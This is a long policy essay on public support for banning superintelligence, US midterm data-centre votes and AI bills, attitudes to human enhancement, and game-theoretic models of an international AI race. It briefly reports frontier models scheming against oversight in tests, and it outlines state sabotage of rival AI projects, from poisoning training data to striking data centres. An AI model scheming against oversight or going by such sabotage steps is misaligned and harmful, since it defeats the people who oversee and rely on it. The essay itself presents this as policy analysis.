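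Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, likewise found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, while most wanted to slow it down.

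Most Americans would rather regulate AI than ban it. For superintelligence, though, regulation may amount to a ban. If companies must show that they can control it before they build it, and none can, then none may build it. The decision would really belong to whoever judges whether a company has shown control. The 82% agreement with this requirement probably overstates support for it, because people tend to agree with statements that mention no drawbacks.

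In Politico's survey, more people preferred a pause than preferred to continue in all six countries, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to the Romanian report Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Public First asked its questions within a week of Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, which may have raised the figures. But American opposition is older than that. In September 2023, 63% of voters in a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, as reported in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*

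People feel more warmly about AI in general. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This is consistent with the other results, since people can like the tools they have and still not want much stronger ones.

### Holding an opinion and voting on it

A poll counts every answer equally, but politicians care most about opinions that change votes. Suppose 60,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want to ban superintelligence, and 2% of them would switch candidates over the issue. Among the 40,000 who oppose a ban, 5% would switch. A candidate who endorses the ban would gain 1,200 votes and lose 2,000, even though most voters agree with her.

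In April 2013, for example, polls showed that about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks on all gun buyers, but a Senate proposal to extend the checks failed because it won 54 votes and needed 60.

Voters also need candidates who disagree with each other. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. The parties' leaders had given voters little basis for choosing between them. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes how Democrats considering a run for president in 2028 avoided taking a position on Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. In Michigan, the Republican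 nominee for the Senate backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and the Democrat who beat him was also outspoken about the centres.

Americans are also more likely to see a high risk of familiar harms from AI than of extinction. In October 2026, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk to jobs and 73% a high risk of hacking, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A candidate who wants votes for AI regulation may therefore do better to talk about jobs than about superintelligence, and any resulting law may deal mainly with jobs.

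### What decided the midterms

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their choice for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Commentators quoted the combined figure, 56%, after the election. But Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans.

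Both claims can be true, because a voter can name more than one major factor. The exit poll does not show how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

Better evidence comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that the link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centres because they had already turned against President Trump, who had praised the centres loudly.

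Individual races are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won by about five points. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but lost to a Democrat who wanted a full moratorium. Democrats also won Senate seats in Mississippi, South Carolina and Kansas, so Brown and Abbott's opponent might have won because of the national swing even if data centres had not been an issue.

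### What the data centre votes show

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November and finds that voters took the restrictive side in 40. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or supported them. By this count, the common claim that more than 40 restrictions passed, which appears in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), is wrong. Other trackers used different lists, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count of 44 restrictions.

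The 27 successful measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Two were only statements of opinion. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the most common limit in the Midwest was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. If an advanced chip and its cooling need 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, 25 megawatts would run about 12,500 to 17,000 chips, near the bottom of the range for training a frontier model. Such a cap could keep out the largest training centres, but a developer can build in another county.

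These votes are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A voter may oppose a data centre because it would raise her electricity bill, even if she has no objection to superintelligence, or support one for the tax revenue even if she fears superintelligence. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment when they explained their opposition to data centres, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. The votes also took place where local opponents or officials had put the question on the ballot, so the towns are not a random sample of American towns.

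Still, attitudes to AI seem to explain part of the opposition to data centres. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing it with no special rules for AI. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included rules on AI safety, security and jobs. Those rules would not have reduced the data centre's noise or water use, so perhaps a third of the support for a ban depended on how the government regulated AI. However, the question itself had prompted people to think about AI.

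Politicians have seen that opposing data centres is popular in both parties, and a few who won their elections want much stronger restrictions on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed banning superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable systems.

### The bills and their sponsors

Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced his bill on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Like the Hawley–Blumenthal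 definition, it covers human-level machines.

The bill would also ban systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as an ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers have caught frontier models scheming against oversight in tests, so a broad reading of the clause on deception could outlaw models that companies sell today. A regulator who read it more narrowly would have to decide how much deception to allow. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review developers' plans, approve models before public release and work with the State Department on international bans.

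The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, is less drastic and has eleven co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give the government a power designed for AI, in place of the export law it probably used against Fable 5. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet if officials cannot tell in advance which training run is dangerous.

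| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator is ready |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards are in place |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency suspensions |
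| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies able to shut down their systems, and let Homeland Security order it after certain catastrophes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers |

Calls for an outright ban have come mainly from the left, while members of both parties support audits, reporting duties and liability. The House also has a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson oppose binding limits, which puts them further from the Democrats than many Republican legislators are.

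Republican and Democratic voters hold similar views on AI policy. The AI Policy Institute found that 77% of Republican voters and 82% of Democratic voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Data for Progress found that 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported the Sanders–Casar plan. The parties differed more in Politico's poll, perhaps because it mentioned the benefits of continuing AI development. In that poll, 44% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, compared with 58% and 28% of Harris's voters, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

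### The votes a law needs

A Senate minority can delay a bill indefinitely with a filibuster, and the Democrats' 56 seats are too few to end one. Lau and colleagues say the Democrats will lead the House by at least 259 to 173, which is short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

| Hurdle | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
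| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 of 173 |

For each Democrat who votes no, one more Republican has to vote yes. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that a veto-proof bill would either need more public concern than exists today or have to be too weak to be of much use. He favours strong regulation, so his pessimism about a veto is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

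Congress has come close to such majorities on related subjects. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres. But senators who agree about electricity costs may not agree to stop a training run.

Legislators can also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. That makes a veto harder to justify, but still possible. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Committees can question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests, and senators can delay nominees whose views on AI they oppose. Neither step can stop a developer directly, though the testimony might persuade more legislators to try.

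Before any of these votes, Democrats must decide which committees will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen on 1 December to remain Democratic leader. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, and Schumer has not said whether he supports one. A chair who gives up jurisdiction over AI loses influence over one of the most important subjects in Washington, while everyone benefits from a quicker law, so rivalry can delay a bill that most of the chairs support.

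Wiblin expects that a veto-proof majority in Congress would require another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. He also expects campaigners to unite behind the slogan "ban superintelligence" because it is easy for the public to understand. If so, Congress might be most willing to act when most of its members know least about the details, and the quality of the law could depend on drafts specialists had already written.

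### California, New York and Illinois

The states acted first. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic harm and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although polls had shown broad support. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to report safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects whistleblowers, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

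New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will place similar duties on large developers from January 2027. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. A law of August 2025 prohibits AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Another, in force since January 2026, forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. Both laws address harms that people can already recognise. They would also apply to a superintelligent therapist or recruiter, but they do not stop anyone from building one.

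The California and New York laws affect how companies develop frontier AI but do not try to stop them. They make officials more likely to learn of a dangerous model, although a company that reports its risks honestly may continue to train it. The laws also influence development in other states, because a developer can hardly keep a separate safety plan for each one.

Congress could still override state AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate it until Congress acts, and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Members are still divided over how far a new federal law should replace state rules, according to CityNews. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act, which would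 leave stricter state laws in place. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, won a House seat in November and will vote on the act.

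## Public acceptance of human enhancement led by elites

Human enhancement is the use of medicine, genetics or devices to raise healthy people's abilities. Many futurists expect it to begin with a few rich or technically skilled people and then spread. Ray Kurzweil compares it to the mobile phone, which only the wealthy could afford while it worked badly and nearly everyone could afford once it worked well. The Princeton biologist Lee Silver was gloomier in *Remaking Eden* (1997), where he imagined a United States in 2350 in which a tenth of the population carry added genes and run the economy, while everyone else works for them. Some of the first customers might also be building AI, since *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022) links the transhumanist movement to powerful figures at companies such as Google and SpaceX.

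### Why voters might refuse

Democracies might stop this process before it spreads. The argument that they would has three premises:

1. Early enhancement will be scarce, and mostly the rich will have it.
2. People will see scarce enhancement as unfair.
3. Majorities can block what they see as unfair.

Even if all three are true, voters may not block enhancement. People who resent that only the rich can have something may want the state to pay for it instead, as James Hughes does. The argument works only if voters also prefer a ban to a subsidy and care enough to act on that preference.

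### How long enhancement stays scarce

Polygenic embryo screening is the closest thing to genetic enhancement on sale today. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA. The laboratory then adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate the embryo's chance of, say, heart disease or high intelligence. The parents choose which embryo to implant.

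Reading the first human genome cost around $3 billion, and reading one now costs less than $1,000. But parents who want to screen embryos also need IVF, which still costs American patients roughly $15,000 to $25,000 a cycle, almost half a century after the first IVF birth. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, a survey by Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), people interested in screening would pay a median of $1,000 for it, even if somebody else paid for the IVF. Governments can cover the cost of IVF, as Israel does for most patients until they have two children.

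Well-off people might be the most likely to use embryo selection even if it were free. Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, surveyed 1,438 Singaporeans in October 2023 and told them to assume that embryo selection cost nothing. Respondents from households earning at least 10,000 Singapore dollars a month put their likelihood of using it at 65% on average, compared with 54% for the rest.

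Kurzweil's comparison with phones is also weak because someone with an old phone can buy a better one, but a person can't exchange the genes her parents chose. If the technology keeps improving, poorer families may always receive an earlier version, and even the first children to be enhanced may end up with outdated enhancements. The first premise is therefore likely to hold for at least the early decades, unless governments pay for enhancement.

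### Equality and consent

Philosophers disagree about whether enhancement would be unfair, and about whether unfairness is the main problem.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share, and that people who engineered themselves beyond it might claim more rights than others. He wanted states to regulate biotechnology and forbid some uses. The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that moral status requires only that a person's capacities pass a threshold, which is why we don't give the cleverest people more rights. An enhanced person would be further above that threshold but would deserve no extra rights. The enhanced might still take some if they held most of the power.

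Michael Sandel, a philosopher at Harvard, considers unfair access a secondary complaint, because a subsidy could fix it. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he objects to parents' wish for mastery over their children, whom he thinks parents should accept as gifts. He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. Successful people share with others partly because they know they were lucky to be born with their talents, and they might feel less obliged to share if their parents had bought those talents. But children don't choose or earn their parents, so someone with purchased genes would be as lucky as someone with natural talent and would have the same reason to share.

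In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic enhancement mainly because the child can't consent. Parents can reasonably presume that a child would agree to be spared a terrible disease, but not that she would agree to be musical. A teenager can rebel against piano lessons but can't undo genes that her parents chose to make her a pianist. She may then feel that her life is not her own and that she is not her parents' equal. Critics reply that nobody consents to their genes, and that genes assigned by chance are just as hard to reject. A general ability such as a good memory would also give a child more choices. Habermas's argument is therefore most convincing against traits that serve one particular plan for a child.

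The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks parents often have a duty to choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, or a life at least as good as the others'. He calls this principle "procreative beneficence". Selecting an embryo wrongs no child in the ordinary way, because a different choice would have produced a different person. He adds that natural abilities are distributed without regard to fairness, so enhancement could reduce inequality. The most serious objection is that choices that are good for each family can be bad for everyone together if the benefit is being ahead of other people.

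University admissions show how this could happen. Haining and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that selection raised a child's chance of entering a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. Suppose 100,000 children compete for 3,000 places, and a selected child is always five-thirds as likely as an unselected child to get one.

| Share of children selected as embryos | Chance for a selected child | Chance for an unselected child |
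|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 3.75% | 2.25% |
| All | 3% | – |

As more families use the service, the others lose more by refusing it. Once everyone uses it, each child has the same chance as at the start, and the families have gained nothing for their money unless cleverer children bring other benefits.

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan argues that governments would have reasons to spread enhancements beyond an elite, much as they had with literacy. Literacy also began with an elite, but each new reader made other people better off, because a literate society produces more. He proposes an international institution to help valuable innovations reach the poor sooner. The main difficulty is that literacy took many centuries to reach most people, and an enhanced elite could use a much shorter head start to secure its position.

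### What people say in surveys

Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac (2016), in *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*, surveyed 4,726 US adults for the Pew Research Center. They asked about editing a healthy baby's genes for a "much reduced risk" of serious disease, a brain chip for a "much improved ability" to concentrate and process information, and synthetic blood for much greater speed, strength and stamina. Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *AI and Human Enhancement*, asked about gene editing and brain chips again in a November 2021 Pew survey of 10,260 adults, but put the enhancement questions to only a random part of the sample.

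| Answer | Gene editing for babies | Brain chip | Synthetic blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016: would want it | 48% | 32% | 35% |
| 2016: inequality will increase, because only the wealthy will have it | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| 2021: would want it | 48% | 20% | Not asked |
| 2021: good idea for society / bad idea | 30% / 30% | 13% / 56% | Not asked |
| 2021: most people would feel pressure to use it | 73% | 60% | Not asked |

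These answers support the second premise, though the 2016 question on inequality included a possible reason for it. In 2021, Pew asked more neutrally whether brain chips would widen the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans, narrow it or make little difference. Of those surveyed, 57% expected the gap to widen and 10% expected it to narrow.

Some people want an enhancement even if they expect it to increase inequality. In 2016, 70% of Americans expected gene editing to increase inequality and 48% wanted it for their own baby, so at least 18% must have held both views. Unfairness also does not seem to be the main source of opposition. If it were, poorer people would probably object more than richer people, but Funk and colleagues found at most modest differences by income. Religion mattered much more. Among highly religious Americans, 64% considered gene editing "meddling with nature",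 compared with 28% of the least religious.

Americans were also less willing to accept larger changes. While 47% thought synthetic blood appropriate if it let people match their own peak abilities, only 28% did if it took them far beyond any known human. They were more willing to accept medical uses, and in 2021, 77% favoured brain chips that would help paralysed people move.

### Attitudes to embryo selection

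Embryo screening is more popular than brain chips, at least when people first hear of it. Furrer and colleagues explained it to about 1,427 US adults and asked how they would vote on whether it "should be allowed". They found that 77.5% would vote to allow it and 10.9% to disallow it. Support depended on the purpose: only 36.9% approved of screening for intelligence, and 22.6% were unsure. The sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives. In a separate experiment with 192 people, approval was lower among those who first read a list of possible problems, mostly because more of them were unsure rather than because more disapproved.

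People may also use information they hesitate to ask for. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, studied 1,467 Americans. In one group of 735 people, 65% were willing to test embryos for low IQ and 79% for heart disease. The other 732 saw test results for pairs of embryos and had to pick one from each pair. An above-average chance of low IQ made an embryo 32 percentage points less likely to be picked, compared with 40 points for heart disease. The pattern was much the same in a sample of 623 Chinese adults.

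These choices were hypothetical, and real tests predict intelligence much less well than the scenarios implied, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's press release *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*. Earlier surveys had asked about selecting for high IQ, which probably sounds less acceptable than avoiding low IQ. Savulescu, who has long defended selection, is the study's senior author and also worked on the Singaporean survey. But the journal accepted the design and analysis plan before the team collected any data, which limits how much anyone's opinions could have shaped the results.

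Other surveys are less favourable. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative American research group, wants federal limits on screening. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports that four in five of 1,100 US adults had "at least some concerns" about how people could use the technology. This is compatible with Furrer's result, because someone with concerns may still vote to allow screening. BioEdge (2025) cites a 2016 survey covering 185 countries in which only 18% agreed with gene editing for intelligence.

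Attitudes also differ between countries. Haining and colleagues asked Singaporeans questions from an American study that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. On average, Singaporeans put their likelihood of using embryo selection to improve a child's chances of university admission at 57%, and Americans at 43%. For gene editing, the averages were 48% and 34%. These are averages of answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 38% of Americans thought themselves more likely than not to use embryo selection, and 28% gene editing. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, misreported the American averages as the share of people who would use each service. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* (2026) found that 55% of Muslim undergraduates rejected embryo screening and about 21% accepted it.

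Professionals are often more hostile to embryo selection than the public is. MIT Technology Review (2023) quotes the geneticist Shai Carmi, one of Furrer's co-authors, contrasting the "generally negative attitudes" of researchers and health professionals with the attitudes of everyone else. If a country restricts embryo selection, its doctors and ethicists may therefore have influenced the decision more than its voters did.

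### Whether opposition fades

The history of IVF suggests that people can change their minds quickly. Most Americans objected to it in a 1969 Harris poll, and the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on the research. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60% were in favour in another Harris poll. In Meyer's survey, 78% thought IVF was morally acceptable or not a moral issue.

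Public opinion on human cloning has not reversed in this way. Gallup has asked Americans about it almost every year since 2001, when 7% found it morally acceptable. Acceptance peaked at 16% in 2018 and was back at 9% in May 2026. Acceptance was similarly low among Democrats, Republicans and independents, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

One likely reason for the difference is that IVF had patients who clearly needed it and soon produced a healthy baby that everyone could see, while cloning has had neither. Embryo screening looks more like IVF, because it starts as an addition to a familiar treatment and is offered as a way to prevent disease. Brain chips may also be introduced as medical treatments, but growing familiarity has not yet made the public more accepting of them. The share of Americans who saw them as meddling with nature rose from 51% in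 2016 to 63% in 2021, although Pew changed its description of the chips slightly.

Parents' demand further complicates the prediction. A parent who expects to feel pressure to edit her baby's genes might vote for a ban to escape a competition she would otherwise join. She might just as easily want gene editing for her own child before others get it.

### What states did about cloning, gene editing and screening

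Governments responded quickly to the prospect of human cloning. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005, with 34 countries opposed.

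Congress never banned cloning people, though several states did. In a Gallup poll of January 2003, 86% of Americans thought that cloning to produce a birth should be illegal. The House voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but senators could not agree on whether to let scientists clone embryos for research. The public was split on that too, with 59% for a complete ban and 34% for a research exemption. This weakens the third premise, because it shows that even a large majority can fail to get a law if its members disagree about a related question.

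In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has explicitly punished people who implant edited or cloned human embryos. In the United States, Congress had already used a clause in the 2016 budget to stop regulators from considering trials involving edited human embryos, and it kept renewing the clause. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Progress Educational Trust describes the editing of human embryos as illegal in most jurisdictions.

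These bans show that states can restrict enhancement before people start buying it. They are weak evidence for the fairness argument, because officials justified them mostly by citing safety and human dignity, and hardly anyone was trying to buy enhancements.

Governments have been less consistent about embryo screening, which companies already sell. Furrer and colleagues note that US rules do not limit what companies may screen for. Singapore forbids the practice. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects its use to grow because parents want desirable traits, and urges policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases. EPPC proposes that Congress ban or restrict the sale of tests that claim to predict an embryo's intelligence or appearance. Congress would find this harder than banning cloning, because companies would lose sales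 and would-be parents would lose access to the tests.

People can also travel abroad for procedures that their own country bans. In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy summarized an investigation by STAT, a medical news outlet, which found that clinics in countries without rules now routinely sell "three-person IVF" to foreign patients. The technique, which the United States prohibits, uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on certain diseases. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company wants to edit embryos to prevent hereditary disease.

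Haining and colleagues warn that a ban could increase inequality because only the affluent could afford to go abroad. They are right about the gap between those few and everyone else, but a ban that some people evade may still protect most people. In the university example, an unselected child's chance is 2.8% if a tenth of families use selection and 2.25% if half do. A ban that reduced use from half to a tenth would leave unselected children better off, even though it would give the remaining users a larger advantage.

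### Machines built by a small elite

Rainie and colleagues came closest to testing whether people who resist enhancement would also resist machines. They randomly assigned respondents to answer questions about either enhancement or AI, and worded some questions similarly in both sets.

| Answer in November 2021 | Brain chips | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Bad idea for society / good idea | 56% / 13% | 44% / 26% |
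| Would not want to use one | 78% | 63% |
| Would increase the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans | 57% | 46% |
| Should meet higher safety standards than existing products | 83% | 87% |

People were warier of the chips on most questions, but they seem to have judged each product by its use. They did not reject everything that alters human abilities or accept every machine. More people thought robotic exoskeletons, which workers would wear to lift heavy loads, were a good idea than a bad one.

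The comparison is limited because driverless cars are not more intelligent than their owners, the survey took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the questions did not mention who would build or control the technology. The results therefore can't show whether voters would resent an elite's machines as much as they might resent its genetic enhancements.

People may resist machines less than human enhancement, because much of the opposition to enhancement concerns the body, and a machine in a data centre doesn't alter anyone's body. Besides the worry about meddling with nature, 78% of respondents expected people to use brain chips before the health effects were fully understood, and 53% would have found the chips more acceptable without surgery.

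But nobody can decline the effects of a superhuman machine. Someone who dislikes brain chips can refuse one, even if she loses a promotion to a colleague who has one, but she can't opt out if a superhuman machine lowers her wages or escapes its makers' control. In Pew's survey, 59% said brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, which voters can't do with someone else's machine. Habermas worried about a child who has to live with a choice that others made for her, and superhuman machines would put everyone in that position.

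The complaint about unfairness would also shift from unequal access to unequal control. Falling prices or a subsidy could largely remove unequal access to an enhancement. They would do much less about unequal control of a machine, because millions of people might rent it cheaply while a few still decided what it could do and for whom.

This difference may affect how people act politically. A parent who objects to embryo selection can avoid it in her own family without seeking a ban. People who object to superintelligence, a majority in several American polls, can avoid it only by persuading a government to stop it. They therefore have more reason to want a law, though each of them still has little selfish reason to work for one.

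## Rivalry and agreement between states

If voters persuade their government to stop developing superintelligence, development stops only in their own country. If a rival state carries on, those voters will still have to live with a superintelligence, one that the rival owns. A government can therefore try to build superhuman AI first even though it fears the technology and knows that its voters do too.

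### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs are invented. A state gets 10 if it wins, −10 if it loses, and 0 if both hold back. Any race, whether one state or both take part, ends in catastrophe with probability p, and each state then gets −100. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

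| What happens | Average result for a state | If p is 5% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p | 4.5 | −12 |
| Only its rival races | −10(1 − p) − 100p = −10 − 90p | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −100p | −5 | −20 |

If the rival races, the state does better by racing too for any p below 1, because the catastrophe may happen either way and racing gives the state an even chance of winning. If the rival holds back, the state does better by racing only when 10 − 110p is above zero, which means p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

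When p is below 1/11, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get −100p, although both would have got 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking a promise of restraint. When p is above 1/11, a state does best to hold back if its rival also holds back. Neither wants to cheat, but each may race because it expects the other to, so the problem is trust. An agreement therefore has to punish cheating when states see little danger, but when they see more, it may only need to assure each state that the other will hold back.

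How much reassurance a state needs depends on p. A state does better to hold back if the probability that its rival will do the same is above (1 − p)/(10p). This threshold is 90% when p is 10%, 40% when p is 20%, and 10% when p is 50%.

However, both governments have to be worried. If Washington puts p at 5% and Beijing puts it at 20%, Washington races anyway, and Beijing expects this and races too.

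The threshold of 1/11 follows from the invented values. A leader who thought winning was worth 100 would race alone at any risk below 50%. The cost of losing doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust a state needs. If losing cost as much as a catastrophe, a state that put p at 20% would have to be 79% sure of its rival instead of 40%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They also recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which is about 30,000 times lower than the model's threshold.

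The model uses the same p for two hurried projects as for one unhurried project, although two hurried projects are probably more dangerous. It also leaves out governments' ability to slow down gradually, watch each other for years and respond to what they see. This can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma if nobody can win in a single move. Finally, the model omits companies, which build the machines and race one another inside the same country.

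### Prizes and taxes

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled a race among many teams, which could be companies or government laboratories. Naudé summarised the results in 2019 in the World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*. Only the strongest teams enter when the winner takes everything, entry is expensive and success is unlikely. Governments therefore need to ease competition among those few teams more than they need to keep others out.

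Naudé suggests that governments offer a second prize by promising to buy a system that comes close to superintelligence. Teams would then have less reason to cut corners to come first. Governments could also tax the winner according to how friendly or unfriendly its machine was, with a top rate so high that it amounted to nationalisation.

A second prize would also help in the two-state model. If it cut the loser's loss from 10 to 2, the trust needed at a p of 20% would fall from 40% to 29%, although the threshold would stay at 1/11. But developers already earn large sums from models that fall short of superintelligence, and this income has not made them noticeably more patient. It also funds their next attempt. The tax might restrain a company, but nobody can tax a state that has won, and officials would have to measure a machine's friendliness before it did any harm.

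### Sabotage as a deterrent

In a joint paper, Center for AI Safety director Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang would rely on threats more than trust. They expect that if one state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because the rivals would be in danger whether the state kept control of its machine or lost it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

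A rival would start with espionage. It could then use insiders to tamper with training data, or have hackers covertly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect itself, because missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. So they believe the great powers are already vulnerable to this kind of sabotage and need to make the situation safer. They want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs a chatbot.

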